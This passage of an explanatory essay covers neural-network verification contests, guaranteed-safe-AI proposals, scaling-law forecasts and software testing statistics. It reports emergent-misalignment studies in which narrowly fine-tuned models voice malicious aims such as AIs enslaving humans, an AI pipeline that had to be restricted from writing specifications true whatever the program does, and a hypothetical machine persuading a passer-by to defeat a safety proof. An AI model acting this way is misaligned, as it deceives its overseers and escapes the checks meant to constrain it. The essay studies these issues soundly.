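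3. For each input *x*, add units that compute *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1). The result is 0 if *x* is 0 or 1, and positive anywhere in between.
4. Add everything up to get the output.

The output is never negative. It reaches 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every condition holds. So a fast, exact method for telling whether such a network's output can reach 0 could be used to solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and every other problem in NP too. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, although nobody has proved it.

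Like the time hierarchy theorem, this result concerns the worst cases. Researchers hold a yearly contest for programs that verify neural networks, and the 2026 contest included 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. Four programs got all 100 right within the time limit.

### What verification programs can now do

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 programs did in July 2026. Each task consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A program can prove that the specification holds, find an input that breaks it, or fail to do either. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main part of the contest. It mostly uses improved versions of the two methods used on the fan: bounding the outputs, and splitting the problem into cases when the bounds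 are too loose.

| Networks | Adjustable numbers per network | What the specification requires | Tasks the winner settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Limits on the turning advice | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same label for reworded sentences | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Same label after small changes to pixels | 18 of 18 |
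| Medium image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small changes to pixels | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after small changes to pixels | 123 of 200 |

The ACAS Xu tasks show how much the methods have improved. The first attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 contest, three programs each settled all 186 tasks, taking less than two minutes per task.

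A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The VGG16 network is about 2,000 times as big as the vision transformers, but some of its tasks allowed only a single pixel to change. Transformers also contain more complicated operations than ReLU. The transformer tasks excluded any that a simple method could solve, so 123 out of 200 isn't an estimate of how often verification succeeds on transformers in general.

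Another entrant, ACT, claimed to have proved all 200 of the transformer tasks. This result is hard to interpret because the proposers had removed nearly all the tasks with a known counterexample, so a program that wrongly answered "proved" every time would look perfect. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers elsewhere in the contest. Even α,β-CROWN got one answer wrong, on a set of tasks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Verification programs can have bugs like any other program, and the organisers want future entrants to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as Isabelle did for seL4.

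Many verification methods use a model that assumes exact arithmetic, but real computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues explain that a counterexample very close to the limit can appear or disappear depending on the software that runs the network.

The specifications are also narrow. A proof about VGG16 covers only one picture and the small changes to it that the specification allows. Nobody has a formal definition of "contains a cat" that would cover every picture.

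The sentence classifiers show how hard it is to do better. One is meant to recognise when somebody asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a small network then classifies. The researchers reworded each sentence in many ways, treated the resulting lists as points, and drew the smallest box that contained them. The specification requires the network to give every point in the box the same label. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Some points in a box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may be harmless. An untried rewording may also lie outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The much larger language model that produces the numbers is unverified.

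### Giving up one of three things

Agarwal argues that designers can choose any two of three properties for a checker, but not all three. A checker is *sound* if it never approves a machine that breaks the specification, *complete* if it approves every machine that meets the specification, and *tractable* if its running time is bounded by a fixed power of the machine's size.

Splitting into cases is sound and complete, but can take far too long. Pushing a range of inputs through the network is sound and tractable, but sometimes fails to approve a good machine, as it did with the fan. A checker that approves everything is complete and tractable, but useless because it also approves bad machines. Agarwal also classes ordinary tests and ratings of chatbots as unsound, since a machine can pass them and still misbehave in situations they don't cover.

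She gives two arguments for the limit. The first uses Katz's result, which implies that a checker with all three properties would solve an NP-complete problem quickly. The second involves a machine that outputs 1 if its input is above some threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the machine is acceptable if its threshold is at most 0.05. Machines with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same outputs except on inputs between those two numbers. A checker that tries a limited number of inputs may not try any in that range, and if it is sound, it then has to reject both machines, including the acceptable one.

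This second argument assumes that the checker can only try inputs. That is true of outsiders, like the people Turing challenged with his Manchester program, but a designer can read the threshold in the program and compare it with 0.05. The fan example also shows that somebody who knows the weights can draw conclusions about infinitely many inputs without trying any. So Agarwal is wrong to present the second argument as a barrier for every fast checker.

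Her main conclusion doesn't need it, because Katz's result is enough for ReLU networks if most computer scientists are right about NP. But that result is about a checker for all such networks, and designers can try to train one that is easy to check. Kaulen did this with image classifiers for the 2026 contest. One of them labelled 83.5% of the test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% of the pictures would keep their correct label if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. A wider network labelled 85.4% of the unchanged pictures correctly, but the proven share fell to 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the pictures, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network. The designer had to choose between slightly better accuracy and more provable behaviour.

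### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of assurance to much more capable machines. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), they define a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative guarantee built from three components: a world model (a description of how the machine's actions affect its surroundings), a safety specification, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be less than absolute, such as a limit on the probability of harm.

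The proposal is more practical because the world model can err on the side of caution. Suppose a machine controls the water flowing into a 1,000-litre tank that now contains 400 litres. The pipe delivers at most 50 litres a minute, and a separate timer shuts it after ten minutes. In a cautious model, the machine keeps the pipe fully open and nothing drains out. Even then the tank will contain at most 400 + 10×50 = 900 litres, so it can't overflow. The engineers don't need to predict the machine's decisions, however intelligent it is.

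The effort required is an obvious difficulty, since the proof for a kernel of under 10,000 lines took years. AI is starting to help with this. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026), a preprint from May, describes how an AI pipeline wrote the specification, model and proof for PocketFlow, a small program that lets AI systems take actions. The proof holds whichever action the AI system chooses, provided the program can represent it, so it doesn't depend on how the system's neural network behaves. AI can also write verification programs. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 contest, settled 3,108 tasks with no penalties, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

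People can trust a proof written by an untrustworthy AI, because a proof checker rejects faulty steps whoever wrote them. But the checker doesn't establish that the specification is the right one. Moon and Varshney had to restrict the information their pipeline could use, to prevent it from writing a specification that is true whatever the program does. If an AI writes the specification too, somebody still has to read it and decide whether it covers what people care about.

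It is harder to account for the world outside the machine. The tank proof fails if the machine can persuade a passer-by to put a hose in the tank, which the engineers may never have considered. Similarly, Agarwal thinks that when a proof covers a limited range of inputs, it is harder to make sure the range includes everything the machine will meet in use than to carry out the verification. For a general-purpose chatbot, nobody has a precise definition of harm or a model of everything its answers might lead people to do.

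Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model doesn't have to be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people will use the system. Engineers can leave the weather out of the tank's model if the tank is indoors. They can also use several world models, or assign probabilities to them, if they aren't sure which is right.

This is a good answer for machines with a narrow job and few ways to affect anything else. It is weaker for machines that deal with people, because the designers have to decide what to leave out of their models, and the proof can't check that decision. Using many models doesn't help if none of them includes the hose. The tank's engineers could rely on a known limit, the capacity of the pipe. A comparable proof about a chatbot would need a limit on how far its words can change what people do, and nobody knows that limit.

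## Forecasting a neural network before it is trained

Nobody can prove much about how a large chatbot will behave, but its developers can forecast some of its behaviour before training it, by training smaller models and extrapolating from them. This works well for a model's average error and less well for its scores on particular tasks. Forecasting how a model will tend to behave when it could act in several ways is harder still.

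### Choosing the objective and the data

The designers of a neural network choose its training data and an objective, which is a rule for scoring its behaviour. A program called an optimiser then adjusts the network's weights to improve the score, and the resulting behaviour may be something the designers never thought of.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of this kind from researchers who evolve programs by copying the best ones with random changes. In one experiment, the researchers wanted networks that could learn during their lifetime which objects were food and which were poison. They randomly changed which objects were edible in every generation, so that networks couldn't inherit the answers. Some networks scored very well even though they had almost no connections and ignored most of what their sensors detected.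 Food and poison had always been presented alternately, so a network could get everything right by eating every other item, without recognising any of them. The researchers fixed this by shuffling the order.

Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often optimisers surprise people. Like the overflow on Ariane 5, the trick in the food experiment was predictable, but only to someone who had noticed the alternation.

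Turing thought that a teacher could partly predict a learning machine's behaviour without understanding its insides. For language models, this is most true of one number, the loss.

### The scaling law

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It gives every possible token a probability, and its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.30. Developers average the loss over a large amount of text.

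A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data or computing power. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to their losses:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network, mostly weights) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The terms have the following meanings:

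- *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue.
- *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss because the network has a limited size.
- *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss because it has had a limited amount of training.

The fit gave *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the calculation is:

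1. (7 × 10^10)^0.34 is about 4,868, and 406.4/4,868 is 0.083.
2. (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 is about 2,517, and 410.7/2,517 is 0.163.
3. *L* = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a probability of about 14% for the correct token.

These figures are for Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusions. Training Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, took about as much computing power but used only 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on over four times as much data, would perform better for the same computing power. Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, even though the largest models used to fit the formula had only about 16 billion parameters.

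But the constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the formula didn't fit them well, for two reasons. The original paper had rounded the exponent β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical data set. The fitting program had also stopped too early, which the original researchers confirmed. The original paper's margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required around 600,000 training runs.

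The corrected formula is

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

and gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, close to the earlier figure. But the two versions disagree about what would happen if the developers used more data. With ten times as many tokens, the original formula gives 1.86 and the corrected one 1.93, so the original promises almost twice the improvement. The main practical advice survived the correction, since the new fit also recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. The original constants had implied about 70, even though Hoffmann and colleagues used 20 for Chinchilla.

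A scaling law of this kind summarizes past training runs, and it may not hold for larger ones. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best model size for a given compute budget followed a slightly different trend in small models than in larger ones.

### How OpenAI forecast GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained small models by the same method as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power, and fitted

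*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

where *C* is the computing power for training, *c* is the loss that would remain however large *C* became, and *b* is negative. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results, they forecast its final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own program code that was not in the training data. The forecast was very accurate.

Loss matters little to customers, so OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's score on part of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It measured how often smaller models, trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, solved each problem. It then extrapolated the average logarithm of this pass rate. Averaging across problems mattered because a larger model sometimes does worse than a smaller one on a single problem. OpenAI recorded the forecasts before GPT-4's training finished.

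OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published graph shows the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very close. OpenAI reported that its forecasts for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

Extrapolating from small models works only if they can solve a problem at least occasionally. With enough attempts, a developer can measure a success rate of one in 10,000, but cannot extrapolate from a rate of zero. The hardest problems may be the ones a developer most wants to know about, because they are the most likely to involve an ability that no earlier model had.

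OpenAI also gave an example of a trend that reversed. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, models had to judge whether a bet was a good decision, regardless of how it turned out. Some earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did very well. Anybody who had extended that trend would have predicted a poor score. Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's forecasts, because the company did not publish the model's size, data or computing power.

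### Smooth losses and sudden scores

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes, then did much better at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion.

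One benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at its full size of 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be to blame. Google later scored above chance with PaLM, a model of broadly the same kind with 540 billion parameters, so GPT-3's problem was probably its size.

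In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the models' answers. Suppose a model has to write a five-digit sum and earns a point only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole sum right with probability *p*^5.

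| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, while the score starts near zero and then rises sharply. For an answer of 20 digits, *p* = 0.7 gives a score of 0.0008, which would probably appear as zero on a test of 100 questions. At *p* = 0.99 the score is 0.82.

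Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 and its relatives. When they counted wrong digits instead of perfect answers, the models improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, they could see that even the small models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two ways of scoring. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a point only if the model's most probable choice is correct.

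Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete. They showed that the loss on six emergent tasks improves even among small models whose scores stay near chance. But they pointed out that this improvement doesn't predict the model size at which scores will rise sharply. The explanation also doesn't account for jumps on tasks with a single right choice, where no chain of digits has to be correct.

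Both positions are useful to a designer. A company that uses a model to calculate wages needs the whole sum to be right, so the jump in exact answers matters even if accuracy on each digit improves smoothly. But if that accuracy does improve smoothly, the company can predict the sudden jump by measuring *p* in small models, extrapolating it, and raising it to the fifth power.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). A model that gives the right answer a probability of 40% and the other three 20% each chooses correctly, but if one wrong answer rises to 50%, the model fails even though the right answer still has 40%.

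### Two runs of the same recipe

Some jumps remain even with a better way of scoring. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, separating networks that had learned a general method from those that hadn't. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of loss.

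They found the same pattern in a real language model, Qwen2.5, after resetting its last layers to random values and training it further. They did this to 80 copies of the version with half a billion parameters, using training data that included 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies scored near 0% because they never learned to answer in the required format, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. All copies of the version with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25% or higher.

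A skill can appear suddenly in a single series of models while the chance of learning it rises gradually. Suppose this chance is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive sizes, and a company trains one model of each size. The probability that the first two models fail and the last two succeed is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 23%. The company would then see a threshold between the second and third sizes, but in a second series it might appear somewhere else.

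Nobody knows how much the largest models vary in this way, because training one many times would cost too much. Zhao and colleagues' evidence comes from small networks and partly reset ones. If large models behave similarly, developers can at best forecast the probability that a model will have certain abilities, however many small models they train.

### The record on task scores

Forecasts of task scores can do well if the developers keep everything except scale the same. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models at Apple with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted their accuracy *Q* directly from the computing power *C*:

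−ln *Q* = *A*/*C*^α

For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescaled *Q* so that guessing counts as 0. To illustrate the formula, suppose a model gets 30% right, and one with ten times the computing power gets 50%. Their values of −ln *Q* are 1.204 and 0.693, so under the formula each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies −ln *Q* by 0.576. Another tenfold increase would give 0.693 × 0.576 = 0.399, or an accuracy of 67%.

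Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to their smaller runs and used it to forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much computing power, a much smaller increase than OpenAI's factor of 1,000. The average error on 12 tests was about 2 percentage points. It was 0.5 points on a test of science questions and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They left out any run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such scores are too noisy. The method therefore can't be used to predict when a model that is still guessing will begin to succeed.

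Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined results for 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them (39%), the score improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, the scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much, or showed no trend.

Lourie and colleagues also found that small changes in method can alter the trend. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another. The two studies differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. Even the text researchers use to measure the loss can affect which training data seem better.

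The two results conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues used one training recipe and chose 12 popular tests, whereas Lourie and colleagues looked at a wider range of tasks. Some of the missing trends may also be due to a narrow range of models. In one of the two studies that Lourie and colleagues compared, scores on a reading test called BoolQ showed no trend, but a trend was visible in the other, whose models covered a wider range of losses. A company with a fixed recipe can expect a good forecast on a test whose scores follow a clear trend, but it has to check that they do.

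Another approach is to forecast with a neural network. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes one that learned how scores change during training from publicly available models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. But it uses a model's accuracy from earlier in training, so developers can't get a forecast until they have started the run.

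A forecast with an error of 2 points can help a company choose between two training recipes. It is less useful for predicting whether the company's next model will be the first that can break into a bank's computers, because every earlier model may have scored zero.

### What a model tends to do

A language model that can write secure code can usually write insecure code as well, and its loss doesn't show which it will write for a customer. That depends on its dispositions, meaning what it tends to do when it could behave in several ways. Developers shape these partly by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples and can change much more than they intend.

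In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without disclosing the security holes. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code, as expected, but its answers to questions on unrelated subjects also sometimes included malicious advice or the claim that AIs should enslave humans.

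On eight questions the researchers had selected, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers, meaning answers that expressed harmful or hostile aims, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave practically none. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the trained model's rate was about 6%. In a control experiment, the training code was just as insecure, but the users said they needed it for a computer-security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone can't explain the effect, and its apparent purpose seems to matter.

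*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) notes that Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by accident. Edward Turner and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that experts surveyed before the result was published also found it highly unexpected. These people knew how fine-tuning works and could have read every training example.

The training rewarded insecure code, which a model can produce either by learning a narrow habit about code or by becoming malicious in general. The result was surprising because people expected the narrow habit. Anna Soligo and colleagues have since argued that the broad change is easier to induce. If they are right, the designers, like the researchers in the experiment with alternating food and poison, had one solution in mind while the optimiser found another.

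### Does the effect hold up?

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) recounts that Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect with different data, which gave bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. Up to 40% of the resulting models' answers were misaligned. The effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters. This helps with prediction, because a developer can fine-tune a small model with little compute and look for side effects before fine-tuning the large one.

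But the size of the effect is hard to determine. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes experiments in which narrow fine-tuning again caused misalignment, but seemingly minor features of the training data made a large difference. The lengths of the responses largely explained why a few good examples at first seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

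The rates also depend on which questions researchers ask, which AI system judges the answers, and where they draw the line for misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, therefore measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately across eight models and 13 fine-tuning data sets. Models with similar overall rates could behave very differently, so a forecast that 6% of answers will be misaligned would give a designer little idea of what to guard against. The researchers also warn that common tests can confuse misalignment with a loss of ability, since a damaged model may give bad answers without any hostile tendency.

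### Estimating the change from the data

Runjin Chen and colleagues developed a way to estimate such changes before fine-tuning. Their method, in *Persona Vectors* (2025), relies on the network's activations, the numbers that its units pass on while it processes text. It works as follows:

1. Choose a trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and describe it in words.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under instructions that encourage the trait and instructions that discourage it.
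3. Average the activations for each set of answers and subtract one average from the other. The result is the trait's *persona vector*, a direction in the space of possible activations.
4. Take the fine-tuning examples and measure how far their answers lie along this direction. Do the same for the answers that the model itself would have given to those prompts.
5. Subtract the second measurement from the first. A large positive difference is a warning that fine-tuning will strengthen the trait.

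Suppose the model's own answers score 1.1 on average along the direction for sycophancy, and the answers in the training data average 2.4. The difference of 1.3 means that training on the data would make the model more sycophantic. If the answers in another data set average 1.2, the effect should be much weaker.

Chen and colleagues tested three traits, evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts, in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on 24 data sets. Some were meant to produce one of the traits, while others contained mistakes in subjects such as medicine, mathematics and code, as in the emergent misalignment experiments. After fine-tuning, the models' shifts along the persona vectors had correlations of 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly they showed the traits, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Developers can measure these shifts only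 after training, but they can calculate the difference in step 5 without fine-tuning, and it also predicted which data sets would strengthen a trait.

The method also worked on real conversations. Chen and colleagues took chats from a large public collection and found that fine-tuning on those with the highest differences strengthened the traits more than fine-tuning on random ones. This was still true after they removed the examples that an AI judge recognised as showing the trait. The vectors therefore detected something that the judge missed when it read the examples one by one. The experts who looked at the insecure code needed a method that could do this.

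The evidence covers only small models and fine-tuning. Step 2 needs a model that can already follow instructions, so the method can't forecast the character of a network that doesn't exist yet. The method also ranks data sets better than it predicts exact rates, which are uncertain because they depend so much on the questions and the judge.

A designer also has to name the trait in step 1. Someone who suspected that training on insecure code might make a model malicious could have built a vector for malice and checked the data for it before training. Almost nobody suspected this in 2025, and a developer who checked the same data only for sycophancy might have found nothing wrong.

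## How much testing can establish

Once a machine exists, its designers can give it inputs and check what it does, instead of extrapolating from smaller machines. But a machine can pass its tests and still be faulty, as happened with Martin Bryant's chess program Colossus.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show "the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, and at tens of microseconds per multiplication, testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would carry out only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but the designers had to get all of them right because nobody knew in advance which ones users would need.

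Computers are much faster now, but they also handle longer numbers:

| What the routine takes | Possible inputs | Time at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit number | 65,536 | 0.00007 seconds |
| One 32-bit number | 4.3 billion | 4 seconds |
| Two 32-bit numbers | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 years |
| Two 64-bit numbers | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.1 × 10^22 years |

The first two rows are exceptions to Dijkstra's remark. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a programmer can prove that a routine with few possible inputs is correct by trying them all. This works only if the programmer knows the right answers and the routine doesn't depend on anything besides those inputs, such as a value left in memory by an earlier run.

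### The rule of three

Tests that cover only a sample of the inputs can still support a statistical prediction. Suppose a machine fails each test with probability *p*, and the result of one test doesn't affect the others. The probability that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* passes and no failures, the designers can ask how large *p* could be before such a good record became surprising. They usually draw the line at a 5% chance:

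(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, designers who see no failures in 3,000 tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. "95% confidence" means that a machine with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that also depends on what the designers knew before testing. If the machine fails once in *n* tests, the limit rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

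The number of possible inputs doesn't appear in the formula. If a programmer tests a routine that multiplies 64-bit numbers on 3 million random pairs, and every answer is right, the failure rate is probably below one in a million, even though she has tried only about one pair in 10^32. But a failure rate of one in a million would still mean wrong answers for more than 10^32 pairs, so she hasn't shown that the routine is free of bugs.

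### Three billion hours

For a machine that runs continuously, engineers count failures per hour, and the limit becomes 3 divided by the hours of failure-free running. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), the most frequently quoted requirement is that airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10^9 hours. To show with 95% confidence that a flight computer meets this target, its designers would have to run it for 3 × 10^9 hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.

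The target is less extreme than it sounds. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a system that just meets the target has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, and each aircraft has many such systems. But the official requirement for airliners excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini later summed up the regulators' position as demanding a very low failure probability but accepting weaker evidence, because nobody could demonstrate that the probability was that low.

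Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a computer with a one in 10^9 chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a tester would wait more than 1.1 million years to see one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They noted that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

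They also considered whether designers could extrapolate from the improvement they see while fixing bugs. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. On the fitted trend, each fix cut the rate by about three-quarters. To reach the target, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and just finding the 23rd would have taken about 340,000 years of testing.

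Littlewood and Strigini found a similar pattern in the tests of a military command-and-control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them helps less. In one set of large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

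Machines that rarely have to act are much easier to test. For example, a nuclear reactor's protection system has to work only when something else goes wrong. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) recalls that the British reactor Sizewell B needed a protection system that would fail at most once in 10^7 demands. By the rule of three, the designers would have to test the system on 30 million demands without a failure. At one demand per second, this would take just under a year.

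Simulation can also shorten the wait. A million simulated flight computers running side by side would complete 3 billion hours in 125 days. Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but point out that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that checks the results can be trusted. If the simulator leaves out a rare sensor fault, even a billion hours of simulation won't reveal how the flight computer reacts to it. For this reason they deny that there is a fixed limit to what testing can show, although other writers had said they set one.

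### Driverless miles

Driving on the road can also serve as a test. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, and dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

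Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It was driving millions of miles a week, so it probably passed 275 million soon afterwards. The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
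|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance, while Waymo had about three. The difference is far too large to be chance. Waymo publishes its crash list and mileage, so outsiders can repeat the calculation and question the adjustments. For example, Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police. But it doesn't adjust the human rate for airbag crashes this way, and the difference in those crashes is just as large.

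Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed Waymo's reports on 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. The review concluded that other drivers' mistakes caused most of the crashes, which is consistent with Waymo's safety claims.

Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to answer Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths. It doesn't report fatal crashes separately because the comparison wouldn't be statistically significant. Even 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody had died, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so designers can learn about them from far fewer miles.

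The figures support a prediction about driving on surface streets in five metropolitan areas, none of which gets much snow. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars also drive only on roads the company has mapped beforehand. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so they don't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. But if the company keeps operating under the same conditions, it can expect far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have.

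### What the rule of three assumes

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, that the machine doesn't change, and that each kind of input is as common in testing as it will be in use.

Tests aren't independent if they repeat nearly the same situation. A hundred cars that drive down one street in the same storm provide much less evidence than a hundred cars in different places. Tests can also miss failures that build up over time. If engineers restart a program before each one-hour test, even a million tests won't reveal that it runs out of memory after three days.

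A change to the machine weakens the evidence from earlier tests, even if the change was meant to fix a bug. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix could make a program worse by any amount, and that the only way to be confident that it hasn't seems to be another long run without failures. If a fleet of cars drives 12 million miles between software updates and nobody dies, the rule of three gives an upper bound on that version's death rate of 25 per 100 million miles, about 23 times the rate for human drivers.

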